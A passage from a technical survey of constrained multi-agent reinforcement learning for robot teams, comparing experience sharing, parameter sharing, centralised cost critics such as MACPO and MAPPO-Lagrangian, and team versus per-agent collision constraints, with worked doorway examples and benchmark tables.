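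The mismatch in SEAC's own experiments was probably much smaller, because most importance weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5. At probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the weight is 1.5, and the pooled estimate of 0.5 is close to robot i's true rate of 0.4. But robots can behave alike in open aisles and differently at a doorway, so the error could still be large in the few places where robots meet, even if most weights are moderate. Sharing is therefore most reliable for fixed hazards. For collisions between agents, it is reliable only if the agents behave alike or their observations show what the partner is about to do.

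### One network for the whole team

Parameter sharing pools experience more completely, because all agents use copies of one policy network trained on everyone's trajectories. Since all the data come from the same policy, no importance weights are necessary. The network also stays the same size as the team grows.

A shared network has one advantage for safety. When both robots at the doorway move from 0.1 to 0.15, independent learners underestimate the new collision rate by 0.0075. Training a shared network adds the gradients of both robots, which cuts the error to 0.0025 because the sum accounts for both robots changing. The prediction is still far too low for a large jump, and every update changes the whole team's behaviour at once.

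The main drawback is that agents with identical observations cannot take different roles. In the doorway example, with a budget of 0.1, this limits the two robots to a return of about 4.3, compared with 10 when they take different roles.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this loss can grow exponentially with the size of the team. In their game, an even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns a reward of 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and otherwise earns nothing. If all agents choose 1 with the same probability p, each of the two winning combinations has probability pⁿᐟ²(1 − p)ⁿᐟ². This is largest at p = 0.5, so that

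best return with a shared policy / best possible return = 2 / 2ⁿ

The ratio is 1/2 for two agents, as at the doorway without a budget, 1/8 for four, and 1/512 for ten. The game is extreme because only two combinations win. If any equal split counted as a success, ten agents with a shared policy would succeed about a quarter of the time.

Both examples also assume that the agents see exactly the same thing, which real robots rarely do. If one robot is closer to the doorway, the single policy "go if you are closer" gives the two robots different roles. The limit therefore matters only when the robots' observations do not distinguish them.

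### Agent identifiers

The usual remedy is to add an identifier to each agent's observation, such as its number in the team. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a single policy can then represent the best policy of every agent. This works because no two agents have the same input, so one function can contain a separate rule for each. At the doorway, the policy could have agent 1 go and agent 2 wait. Agents with different numbers of actions can also share a network if the designer pads its output to the largest number of actions.

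The proof shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training each kind of team with ten random seeds on two simple games. One game rewards distinct actions, like the doorway, and the other rewards identical actions. The table gives the average rewards.

| | Distinct actions, 2 agents | Distinct actions, 16 agents | Identical actions, 2 agents | Identical actions, 16 agents |
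|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| One network | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One network with identifiers | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Identifiers closed only a small part of the gap when agents had to act differently, and made results worse when agents had to act alike. Tessera and colleagues traced the first problem to conflicting gradients, which arise when two agents with similar observations but different roles push the same weights in opposite directions. When they removed the observations and left only the identifiers, the conflict almost disappeared and rewards rose.

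A larger network may not solve this. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) used a task in which agents must reach a landmark of their own colour but cannot see what colour they are. A shared network given agent identifiers did much worse once there were three colours, and enlarging it in proportion to the number of colours did not help. StarCraft results are mixed. In *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), identifiers improved performance on two maps with few agents, but they did not help and slowed training on a map with 27 agents and on one with mixed unit types.

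HyperMARL avoids the conflict with a second network that takes only a representation of an agent's identity and outputs the weights of that agent's policy. In 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents, its returns were competitive with those of six other methods, and its agents' behavior was about as diverse as that of agents with separate networks.

Safety can require agents to act alike in some situations and differently in others. Robots in an aisle may all need to keep to the right, while robots at a doorway need different roles. In Tessera and colleagues' games, 16 agents with separate networks almost never chose a common action, and 16 agents sharing one network almost never took different actions. A team that has to learn traffic rules and divide up tasks at the same time could have either problem.

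### Sharing only some experience

Sharing more data does not always help. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2023), each agent runs Q-learning with its own replay buffer and sends the others only its most surprising steps, meaning those with the largest prediction errors among its recent steps. The other agents add these steps to their own buffers and train as usual. The agents need only a narrow communication channel and no central learner.

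In Pursuit, a game in which several agents have to surround a target, the total return after 800,000 steps was 181.4 without sharing and 454.5 with it. The best results came from sharing between 1% and 10% of steps. Sharing all steps or a random selection gave no clear gain. SEAC did worse than independent learners at 800,000 steps and caught up only after about 8 million, which was very different from its results in the warehouse. The benefit of sharing therefore depends on the task, the learning algorithm and the amount of data.

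Selective sharing performed better than parameter sharing in Pursuit, where agents have to approach the target from different sides, but equally well in a second game and worse in a third. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the agents are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same observations and actions available and the environment reacts identically to each. They also note that how much an experience surprises the sender only roughly indicates whether the receiver needs it.

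The prediction error comes from rewards, so if collisions appear only in a separate cost, they don't make a step more likely to be shared. A designer could rank steps by the error of a cost critic instead, but the agents would then mostly share outcomes that the critic rated unlikely. They would share collisions where it predicted a 10% chance of one, and safe passages where it predicted 90%. Unless the receivers correct for this selection, they will overestimate rare dangers and underestimate common ones.

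An agent can also request the experience it lacks. In Souza, Ramos and Ralha's *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), two agents learn to balance a pole on a cart. After each episode, an agent sends the other a list of the situations in which it has ten or fewer recorded steps, and the other replies with up to 128 matching steps. Agents that shared this way needed 51% fewer episodes than a single agent, whereas sharing randomly chosen experience gave no improvement.

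Requests of this kind fit the safety argument because they let an agent learn about a dangerous situation without entering it. Failed attempts in this task usually end when the pole falls, so half as many episodes probably also means fewer falls per agent. Because each agent has its own cart and pole, the experiment supports sharing warnings about fixed hazards but does not address the partner mismatch.

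### Sharing networks within groups

Designers can also choose which agents share a network. Christianos and colleagues (2021) first let all agents act at random and record what happens. They then train a model to predict each agent's next observation and reward, with the agent's identity as one input. Agents whose identities lead to similar predictions form a group, and each group trains one policy.

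In a simulated warehouse with 16 robots of two types, robots that shared networks within groups achieved a return of 32.3. A single network shared by all the robots achieved 21.3 with identifiers and 1.0 without them, while separate networks achieved 0.3. Robots with separate networks delivered almost nothing because successes were too rare for each to learn alone. This is strong evidence that sharing can determine whether agents learn a task at all. Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pursue the same aim by giving each type of agent its own region of a single network.

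Grouping does not help at the doorway. The two robots have identical dynamics and rewards, so the procedure would put them in one group. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest repeating the grouping with trained policies. The first stage also raises a safety concern because it relies on random actions, which could cause collisions on real robots. It does need far less data than later training.

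### Collisions in teams with a shared policy

Two studies from 2026 train shared policies for robots that must avoid one another. In one of them, *SRL-MPC*, 15 simulated robots share one network in a space of 10 by 10 metres, and a safety term depends on how close each robot comes to its nearest neighbour. A robot that collides starts again. Collisions are therefore an ordinary part of training, which is acceptable in simulation but would not be in a warehouse.

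In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) prevent collisions during training with a central filter that corrects unsafe actions before the robots carry them out. The robots share one policy and act without the filter after training. Using only local observations, they had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes. An alternative training method that also used a filter led to collisions in up to 44% of episodes. Teams of up to eight robots had no collisions when using a policy trained with three.

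The comparison is between ways of training with a filter, so it does not show how much sharing a policy contributed compared with using separate ones. It does show that a shared policy can achieve very low collision rates when each robot observes the positions and relative speeds of nearby robots. These observations usually differ between robots, so the same network can make one robot yield and another proceed.

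The filter also prevents accidents that the robots could have learned from by sharing experience. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained a standard algorithm with the filter and then switched the filter off, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. Their own method adds artificial states in which robots are about to collide and trains the shared policy to imitate the filter's corrections in those states, so every robot learns from dangerous situations that none of them had to experience.

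## Centralised cost critics in constrained policy updates

Robots that pool their experience can misjudge the risk of a collision because a teammate's data come from encounters with a different partner. A centralised critic reduces this problem by learning from the global state, so it can distinguish a robot alone in an aisle from one about to meet another at a doorway.

The two best-known constrained methods of this kind are MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation) and MAPPO-Lagrangian, both by Gu and colleagues. Each uses one critic to estimate the team's future reward from the global state, and each agent also has a separate critic for each of its costs. MACPO accepts only updates predicted to keep costs within their limits, while MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a cost penalty to the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier.

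### How MACPO updates the team

MACPO relies on an identity called the advantage decomposition. For agents in any order, the advantage of a joint action is a sum with one term per agent:

A(s, a) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₂ | a₁) + … + Aₙ(s, aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each term is the gain from one agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over those of the agents after it. Suppose each robot at the doorway goes with probability 0.1, so the team earns 1.8 on average. If Robot 1 goes, the expected return rises to 9, an advantage of 7.2. If Robot 2 then waits, the return is 10, which adds 1. If it also goes, the return is 0, which subtracts 9. The totals are 8.2 and −1.8, which equal the two returns minus the average of 1.8.

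The agents can therefore update one after another, each taking its predecessors' new policies into account. If no agent's update has a negative expected term, the sum cannot be negative either. One round of MACPO works as follows:

1. The team acts with its current policies, and the critics estimate the reward and cost advantages of the recorded actions.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
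3. The first agent uses the recorded data to predict how a new policy would change the team's return and its own cost. These predictions are called the reward surrogate and the cost surrogate.
4. It looks for the policy with the highest reward surrogate that meets two conditions. Its current cost plus the cost surrogate must be within budget, and the new policy must stay inside a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the old one.
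5. A line search tests the resulting step on the recorded data and shrinks it until the reward surrogate improves and the predicted cost is within budget.
6. If the policy is still over budget, a recovery step moves it in the direction that lowers cost fastest and ignores reward.
7. The next agent reweights the reward advantages to reflect the new policy and repeats steps 3 to 6.

With reweighting, the team does not have to collect new data between agents' updates. If Robot 1 raises its probability of going from 0.1 to 0.15, each episode in which it went counts 1.5 times in Robot 2's reward estimate, and each in which it waited counts 0.94 times. The estimate then approximates the rewards Robot 2 would get with its partner's new policy.

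The trust region limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. Gu and colleagues set the limit at 0.0065 in their experiments with simulated walking robots. With this limit, a robot at the doorway that goes half the time could change its probability of going by about 0.057 in one update. To find the best step in this region, MACPO treats the reward and cost surrogates as linear in the network's weights and the KL divergence as quadratic. It uses the line search partly because these approximations can be wrong.

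### What the guarantee requires

Gu and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of the algorithm, which states that the team's return never falls from one round to the next and that every agent's cost is within budget in every round. This would be a guarantee about training, not just about the finished policy. It rests on a bound for agent i's cost after the whole team has updated:

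new cost ≤ old cost + cost surrogate + ν × (sum of all agents' KL changes)

ν = 4γ × (largest cost advantage) / (1 − γ)²

The last term allows for errors in the prediction. Before each agent updates, the idealised algorithm calculates how much KL change the remaining budgets permit and limits the agent's update to that amount.

The first assumption is a feasible start, meaning that the initial policies already satisfy every budget. If they do not, the permitted KL change can be negative, and the theorem does not establish how long the team will take to become safe. A designer may be able to supply a feasible start. For example, two robots that nearly always wait at the doorway satisfy most budgets, although they gather little experience of going through it.

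The other assumptions are that the algorithm has the exact advantage of every action in every state and controls the largest KL change over all states. With neural networks, the critics only estimate advantages, and MACPO replaces the largest change with an average over the states in its data. Behaviour at a rarely visited doorway can then change a lot while the average stays small. A randomly initialised network may also violate the cost constraint from the start, which Gu and colleagues allow in practice and rely on the recovery step to correct.

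The step sizes used in practice are also far larger than the theorem permits. At γ = 0.99, ν is 39,600 times the largest cost advantage. If that advantage is 1 and an agent is one unit under budget, the whole team's KL change must stay below about 0.000025. Under that bound, a robot that goes half the time could change its probability of going by only 0.0036. The experiments use a KL limit of 0.0065, which is more than 250 times the bound and applies to each agent separately.

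The theorem also assumes that each agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action. Teammates can still affect an agent's later costs by changing the next state. MACPO reweights the reward advantages to account for teammates that have already updated, but it does not reweight the cost advantages, and more accurate critics would not fix this weakness.

Suppose that the doorway budget is 0.04, that a collision incurs its cost in the next state, and that each robot goes with probability 0.19. Their expected cost is 0.036. Robot 1 can raise its probability to 0.21 and predict a cost of just under 0.04, which is within budget. Robot 2 makes the same change because its cost estimate still assumes that Robot 1 goes with probability 0.19. The actual expected cost is then 0.044, about 10% over budget. If MACPO reweighted costs as it does rewards, Robot 2's estimate would include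 Robot 1's change and show that almost none of the budget was left.

The allowance in the bound does not always cover this effect. If γ = 0.5, both robots start at 0.1, and only Robot 2 moves, to 0.11, Robot 1's discounted cost rises by 0.0005. Robot 1's surrogate is zero because its own policy has not changed, and the allowance is only 0.0002. The proof uses an advantage that averages over the teammates' old policies, which is exact only if their changes do not affect the agent's later costs. At γ = 0.99, the idealised steps are small enough to make the resulting error tiny. The practical algorithm drops the allowance, so its errors can be larger, but it measures the cost again before the next round and can correct them.

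A team that improves in every round can still get stuck at a poor equilibrium, as independent learners can. With a budget of 0.04, for example, both robots may settle on going with probability 0.2 and earn 3.2. Equal probabilities earn the least of all the pairs that use exactly this budget. If one robot always went and the other went with probability 0.04, they would earn 9.6 using the same budget. To get there, one robot would first have to become more cautious, which would temporarily lower the return, and the algorithm doesn't allow this because it requires steady improvement.

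Garg and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning offers safety guarantees in theory but not in practice. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes related objections to the single-agent method on which MACPO builds: the method's approximations yield policies that only nearly satisfy the constraint, and recovering from an unsafe start takes extra interaction with the environment.

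### MAPPO-Lagrangian and the delay in the price

MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps MACPO's critics and sequence of updates, but uses Lagrange multipliers instead of searching for a policy that satisfies the cost constraints. Each agent applies the clipped PPO objective to the reward advantage minus its cost advantages, each weighted by its own multiplier λ, and adjusts the multipliers after every gradient step. This is simpler than MACPO because it needs no second derivatives of the KL divergence. Gu and colleagues call MACPO's constraints hard and MAPPO-Lagrangian's soft.

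The drawback is that λ usually starts at or near zero, and cost has little influence until it rises. Suppose two robots share one policy at the doorway, with a budget of 0.1, and switch immediately to the best policy for each new λ. As before, each robot goes with probability 10/(20 + λ). To reduce the collision rate to 0.1, this probability must fall to 0.316, which requires a λ of about 11.6. At λ = 0 the collision rate is 0.25, which is 0.15 over budget, so with a step size of 0.5 the first update raises λ by only 0.075.

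At that pace, λ would take 155 updates to reach 11.6, but it actually takes longer because the excess shrinks as λ rises. After 155 updates the robots still collide in 14.5% of episodes, and they need about 500 updates to come within 10% of the budget.

As long as the cost stays above budget, λ is the step size times the sum of all the excesses so far. With a step size of 0.5, λ therefore reaches 11.6 only after the excesses total about 23. If each update uses 100 episodes, that is about 2,300 more collisions than the budget allowed. These violations all occur during training and are not visible in the finished policy.

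A step size ten times larger would reduce this to about 230 collisions in the example. But real policies respond to the multiplier more slowly, and *Safety-Gymnasium* warns that a high learning rate for the multiplier causes excessive oscillation. The multiplier can also be made to depend on the current excess and its rate of change as well as the running total. In the benchmark's single-agent tests, a method of this kind entered the most unsafe range less often during training than the ordinary multiplier method did.

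The published pseudocode for MAPPO-Lagrangian resets λ to zero at the start of every agent's update. The agent then takes a fixed number of gradient steps, five in the experiments, and the first step optimises reward alone. If the doorway robots reset λ in this way and used a step size of 0.5, λ could never exceed 2.25, even if they collided in every episode, and their collision rate would settle no lower than 0.2. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that five steps can be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training, and suggest using more. Their list of settings also includes a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, so λ may have started above zero in the experiments.

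A designer can avoid the delay with a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess over the limit. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* subtracts κ × max(0, predicted excess) from the objective and proves that the constrained optimum stays the same for any κ at least as large as the correct multiplier. At the doorway, any κ above 11.6 gives a collision rate of exactly 0.1 from the first update. This is easier than choosing an ordinary fixed penalty, which has to be exactly right. The designer still needs a rough estimate of the correct multiplier, because a κ that is too small leaves the team violating the constraint, while a larger κ proportionally increases the worst-case approximation error.

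### Early results on simulated robots

To test both methods, Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of physics simulations in which several agents control different joints of one robot. In the Ant tasks, a four-legged robot runs along a corridor with angled walls and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends within 1.8 metres of a wall or toppled over. In the HalfCheetah tasks, the robot incurs a cost when it gets too close to a moving bomb. For MACPO, the cost limit per 1,000-step episode was 0.2 for Ant and 5 for HalfCheetah.

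MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian often started with unsafe policies but soon brought their costs within the limits and kept them there. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian was less exact early in training. Independent PPO, MAPPO and HAPPO largely violated the constraints. HAPPO, an unconstrained method that also updates agents in sequence, had the highest return, or tied for it, on every task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally had higher returns than MACPO and even outperformed unconstrained MAPPO on the Ant tasks.

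These 2021 results show that the constraints worked on these tasks, but not how much the centralised critics contributed, because none of the three baselines took cost into account. A fair test would need independent learners with their own cost critics and multipliers. The agents were also parts of a single body with a shared hazard, so the tasks did not include collisions between robots.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) gives a second comparison, on robots that receive more reward for moving faster but incur a cost for exceeding a speed limit. The cost budget was 25. Each table entry gives the final policy's return, then its cost. In the task names, "2x4" means two agents that control four joints each.

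| Task | MAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x4 Ant | 4,260 / 894 | 2,423 / 0.0 | 2,169 / 3.4 |
| 4x2 Ant | 4,309 / 950 | 2,171 / 0.0 | 2,172 / 0.2 |
| 2x3 HalfCheetah | 5,058 / 976 | 1,751 / 0.3 | 2,470 / 32.1 |
| 6x1 HalfCheetah | 5,062 / 981 | 1,439 / 0.6 | 1,831 / 9.3 |
| 3x1 Hopper | 2,115 / 565 | 1,002 / 0.0 | 461 / 25.8 |
| 9\|8 Humanoid | 975 / 159 | 527 / 21.0 | 512 / 32.5 |
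| 2x1 Swimmer | 40 / 102 | 28 / 59.7 | −4 / 20.8 |
| 2x3 Walker2d | 2,691 / 575 | 1,619 / 0.3 | 714 / 30.2 |

On 2x4 Ant, MAPPO-Lagrangian eliminated the cost, but its return was 43% lower than MAPPO's; MACPO's was 49% lower. Across the eight tasks, MACPO exceeded the cost limit on four, though only slightly on Hopper, while MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on one, even though MACPO uses hard constraints and MAPPO-Lagrangian uses soft ones. This contradicts what the theorem suggests and fits the view that its assumptions do not hold under the approximations.

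MAPPO-Lagrangian may also have been too cautious. On six tasks it used less than 1 of the 25 units allowed. On 6x1 HalfCheetah, MACPO used 9.3 units and earned 27% more reward. A multiplier that rises too far could explain this. The benchmark starts the multiplier at 0.00001 with a learning rate of 0.78, and an unconstrained team can exceed the limit by more than 900 units, compared with 0.15 in the doorway example. The multiplier therefore rises slowly only when the excess is small relative to the value the multiplier has to reach.

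The table measures finished policies and does not count violations during training. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports that Lagrangian methods oscillate more around the limit during training than methods like MACPO, with more very unsafe and more very safe periods, and that the difference is greater with several agents. MAPPO-Lagrangian may therefore have violated the limit many times before reaching its low final costs.

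### Larger teams and local information

A critic that receives the global state needs a larger input for each robot added to the team. Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian addresses this by replacing the global state with the state of a neighbourhood around each agent. This can work in a large warehouse if distant robots have little effect on an agent's future costs, but it works less well where effects spread far, such as when a queue at one doorway backs up into the next aisle.

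*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) presents SS-MARL, which uses a graph neural network. The agents, obstacles and goals are the nodes of a graph, and links connect each agent to its goal and to whatever it can perceive or communicate with. In each layer, an agent receives a message along every link and weights the messages by their estimated importance. Using several layers lets information from more distant agents reach it. The policy uses the result for a single agent, while the reward and cost critics combine the results for all agents into a fixed-length summary, so the same networks can handle teams of any size.

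The policy update follows MACPO, with a recovery step that can handle several violated budgets at once. Each violated constraint gets a weight that grows exponentially with its excess, and satisfied constraints get none. If an agent is 3 units over its collision budget and 1 unit over its energy budget, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

Du and colleagues tested SS-MARL on a task in which each agent must reach its own goal without hitting other agents or obstacles. Each agent had a budget of one collision per 100-step episode. They also reran MACPO and MAPPO with recurrent networks, which remember past observations, and gave both methods global information, while SS-MARL had only local observations and messages. InforMARL, another graph-based method with a shared policy, had the same local information as SS-MARL but penalised collisions instead of constraining them. The table gives the average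 cost over 100 test runs, followed by the share of runs in which every agent reached its goal. The costs appear to be team totals, since the researchers describe a cost of 7.0 for nine agents as within the constraint.

| Method | 3 agents (team budget 3) | 6 agents (team budget 6) | 9 agents (team budget 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL, shared policy | 2.1 / 100% | 4.1 / 93% | 7.0 / 3% |
| SS-MARL, separate policies | 3.9 / 100% | 6.5 / 38% | 8.5 / 0% |
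| InforMARL | 3.9 / 98% | 11.7 / 52% | 14.0 / 0% |
| MACPO, shared policy | 7.7 / 87% | 23.5 / 0% | 38.2 / 0% |
| MACPO, separate policies | 8.0 / 10% | 25.0 / 0% | 20.0 / 0% |
| MAPPO with a collision penalty | 10.4 / 96% | 13.9 / 6% | 38.1 / 0% |

MACPO did far worse here than on the walking robots. It exceeded the cost limit with every team size, and with six agents it had more collisions than MAPPO with a penalty. Access to the global state was evidently not enough to make its constraint effective. SS-MARL's networks also have a memory, and with only one cost its recovery step is essentially the same as MACPO's. SS-MARL's advantage could therefore come from the graph network or the tuning, and the comparison does not separate the two.

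The comparison with InforMARL is more informative about constraints, because both methods use a graph network, a shared policy and the same local information. SS-MARL's costs were about half of InforMARL's with three and nine agents and about a third with six. SS-MARL learned slightly more slowly, which Du and colleagues attribute to its recovery steps, which lower cost without raising reward. They also found that a larger collision penalty did not make the penalty-based methods safer and prevented their rewards from converging. Within SS-MARL, the shared policy learned much faster than separate policies and had lower costs, so experience sharing and constrained updates worked well together on this task.

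SS-MARL exceeded its cost budget at times during training. In a test with two agents and two obstacles, the average cost approached the budget gradually, whether that was one collision or six. With the stricter budget, the agents learned more slowly and took longer but safer routes. In two further tasks, where the agents had to form a polygon or a line, the cost sometimes rose slightly above the limit before recovery steps brought it down. MACPO's training costs on the navigation task were only slightly higher than SS-MARL's, but its test costs were several times higher, so low training costs did not reliably predict low test costs.

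Du and colleagues then applied a policy trained with three agents to larger teams without further training. With 96 agents, more than 90% of the runs succeeded, compared with 3% for the team of nine trained from scratch. The larger teams had 200 steps per episode instead of 100, which probably explains part of the difference. They had fewer than five collisions per agent, but that alone does not show that they met the original budget, which would allow two in 200 steps. If training with three robots is enough, a designer could still avoid many violations, because far fewer robots would collide while learning.

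## Who is charged when the team breaks a limit

In the navigation task at the end of the last section, each robot had its own limit of one collision per episode. A single collision can involve two robots, so the designer has to decide whether to count it against their individual limits or against one limit for the team.

Individual constraints suit local learning because each agent needs only its own cost and budget, however large the team is. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini et al., 2024) accepts this advantage but argues that safety in cooperative settings is a property of the whole team, since one collision can make everyone fail.

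Dividing a team limit into individual ones also makes it stricter. Suppose six rovers may incur a total cost of 30, and the designer gives each a limit of 5. If every rover stays within its limit, so does the team. But if one rover works in a crowded area and incurs 10 while the others incur 2 each, it breaks its own limit even though the team's total is only 20. It then has to leave the crowded area, even if the task requires a rover there.

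Local limits can cover some joint hazards, such as collisions. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) proves that the whole team avoids collisions if all agents start within their limits and each agent's controller enforces its own. Its assumptions include symmetry, meaning that the minimum distance between two agents is the same from both sides. Local limits work here because both agents in a pair can observe the distance between them and act on it. A cap on the total power use of many buildings is different because no building can observe the total alone.

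Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) take a middle course in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assigning costs to pairs of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but all the pairs share one set of networks. The agents exchange messages to look for the joint action with the best total over all pairs, so a pair's cost doesn't have to be divided between its members. They must therefore communicate during operation. Like their work on buildings, the analysis assumes separable dynamics, so a collision can incur a cost but cannot change a robot's path.

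A team constraint covers every joint hazard that the designer can measure, but it does not identify which agent should change its behavior. The simplest rule is to charge every agent the full team cost, which can still give them different incentives. Suppose Robot 1 goes through the doorway with probability 0.9 and Robot 2 with probability 0.1. Over many episodes, Robot 1 finds that Go adds 0.1 to the expected cost, while Robot 2 finds that it adds 0.9. Robot 2 therefore has the stronger reason to wait, even though the rule does not assign blame for individual collisions.

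This rule gives each robot a noisy signal. If the team has ten such doorways, collisions at the other nine give the team's cost a standard deviation of about 0.9, almost as large as the single collision a robot is trying to detect. And if two robots behave identically, an equal charge makes both more cautious when only one needs to wait.

### E2C and the case for team constraints

Aydeniz and colleagues' method, E2C, builds on MAPPO-Lagrangian and comes in two versions. In the individual version, each agent has its own multiplier and estimates its cost from local information. In the team version, all agents share one multiplier and one cost estimate based on joint information, so they face the same penalty.

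Their theoretical analysis extends MACPO's cost bound to costs that depend on the joint action. As in the original bound, the allowance does not always cover the effect of teammates' updates. The proof starts from the whole team's policy change but then uses the predicted effect of a single agent's change, so it works only if that agent alone updates. Even then, it shows only that a known bound extends to team costs. It gives no reason to expect fewer violations than with individual limits, so that claim depends on the experiments.

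The other part of E2C concerns exploration. A team that never approaches a doorway never collides there, but it never learns to pass through either. Many algorithms encourage exploration by rewarding policy entropy, which means randomness in the choice of action. Near a hazard, random actions cause violations. E2C rewards new observations instead. In the rover tasks, an agent's bonus is

bonus = 1 / (number of times it has made a similar observation in this episode)

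so the first visit to a place earns 1 and the fourth earns 0.25. For more detailed observations, the bonus is log(1 + D), where D is the distance from the current observation to its k-th nearest neighbour among the earlier ones. Aydeniz and colleagues set k to 5 or 10, depending on the task.

They tested E2C in three groups of tasks, with ten runs per method:

- Rovers have to observe points of interest. Several rovers must reach a point at the same time, and the team receives its reward only at the end of the episode. Collisions incur a cost.
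- Three cooperating agents face an opponent that is also learning, in three small games known as particle environments. Collisions again incur a cost.
- Two agents control the joints of one simulated robot, in the Ant and HalfCheetah tasks from MACPO's tests.

The baselines were unconstrained MAPPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with individual limits, the latter with and without a policy-entropy bonus. On the rover tasks, E2C achieved about the same return as unconstrained MAPPO at roughly half the cost. The reported reduction in unsafe behaviour of "up to 50%" is therefore relative to agents that had no incentive to avoid collisions. When the limit was tight, MAPPO-Lagrangian without the entropy bonus had a slightly lower cost than E2C but a much lower return. In two of the particle games, the constrained baselines learned to stand still to avoid collisions.

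The team version outperformed the individual one as the number of rovers grew. In one particle game, it reached its best return in about half the steps the constrained baselines needed and met the cost limit sooner. In the other two particle games, the type of constraint made no significant difference.

These results are training curves of average return and cost, so they are relevant to violations during learning. But Aydeniz and colleagues averaged them over the last 100 episodes, which can hide short bursts of collisions, and gave no total count. A later extended abstract, *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), reports return and cost only at convergence, for two particle games.

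The two versions also differed in more than the type of constraint. The team version estimated cost from joint information, while the individual version used local information. Each individual limit was the team limit divided by the number of agents, which is stricter for the reason given above. Either difference could explain the team version's advantage. The experiments support using team constraints together with a joint cost estimate, but they don't show that charging the team is better in itself.

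### Charging agents by their influence

E2C's team version still gives every agent the same penalty. Zheng and colleagues describe a case where this fails. Three robots push a heavy package towards a goal, with an obstacle in the way. One robot should push sideways to steer the package clear while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three are penalized equally for a crash, the penalty also discourages the two that were doing useful work, and the team may stop making progress.

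SafeDiSTL, their method, charges each agent according to its influence on the violation. It first measures how badly the team breaks the limit at each step, for example by how far the package intrudes into the required clearance around an obstacle. An agent pays only when this exceeds the worst violation so far:

Δcₜ = max(0, violation after step t − worst violation so far)

Suppose the violation measures 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 over four steps. The increments are 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9, the worst violation of the episode. The budget therefore limits the expected depth of the worst violation, and a long violation counts no more than a brief one of equal depth. After the package hits an obstacle hard, lighter contact later in the episode adds nothing to the total.

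Next, SafeDiSTL calculates how sensitive the episode's worst violation is to each agent's action. It does this by differentiating through the simulator, from a smoothed version of the worst violation back to the action, with the other recorded actions held fixed. The calculation covers the whole episode, so it includes delayed effects. If zᵢ is the size of this derivative for agent i, then

wᵢ = zᵢ / (z₁ + … + zₙ)

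charge to agent i = n × Δcₜ × wᵢ

The table shows how three agents would divide the increment of 0.6.

| Agent | Sensitivity | Weight | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 1.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean charge is (1.35 + 0.45 + 0) / 3 = 0.6, the same as the increment. The method divides the charge unevenly among the agents but keeps the team's average the same as under equal charging, where each agent would be charged 0.6.

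A local cost critic predicts each agent's future charges from its own observation, and a centralised critic predicts the team's mean charge from the global state. During training, a penalty keeps the average of the local predictions close to the central one. Both critics receive the worst violation so far, because it determines whether later violations will incur a charge. The policy update uses the reward advantage minus λ times the agent's own cost advantage.

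The multiplier λ depends on the team's actual cost rather than on any agent's charge. With a budget of 0.3, the team in the example is over its limit, but Agent 3 has been charged nothing. If Agent 3 had its own multiplier and adjusted it using only its own charges, it would lower that multiplier while the team was still over the limit.

### What the SafeDiSTL experiments found

Zheng and colleagues trained every method with six random seeds and then tested the finished policies from common starting positions, so their results do not measure violations during training. In the navigation task, four agents had to pass two barriers without losing radio contact. The table gives the percentage of episodes with no violation, followed by the percentage that also reached the goal, which Zheng and colleagues call safe success.

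| Method | Transport, 1 obstacle | Transport, 3 obstacles | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiSTL | 82.0 / 35.6 | 17.4 / 3.5 | 54.7 / 43.9 |
| Equal charges, same running-maximum cost | 74.4 / 0.2 | 62.2 / 0.0 | 2.6 / 2.6 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.4 / 7.0 | 21.2 / 2.2 | 56.6 / 32.8 |
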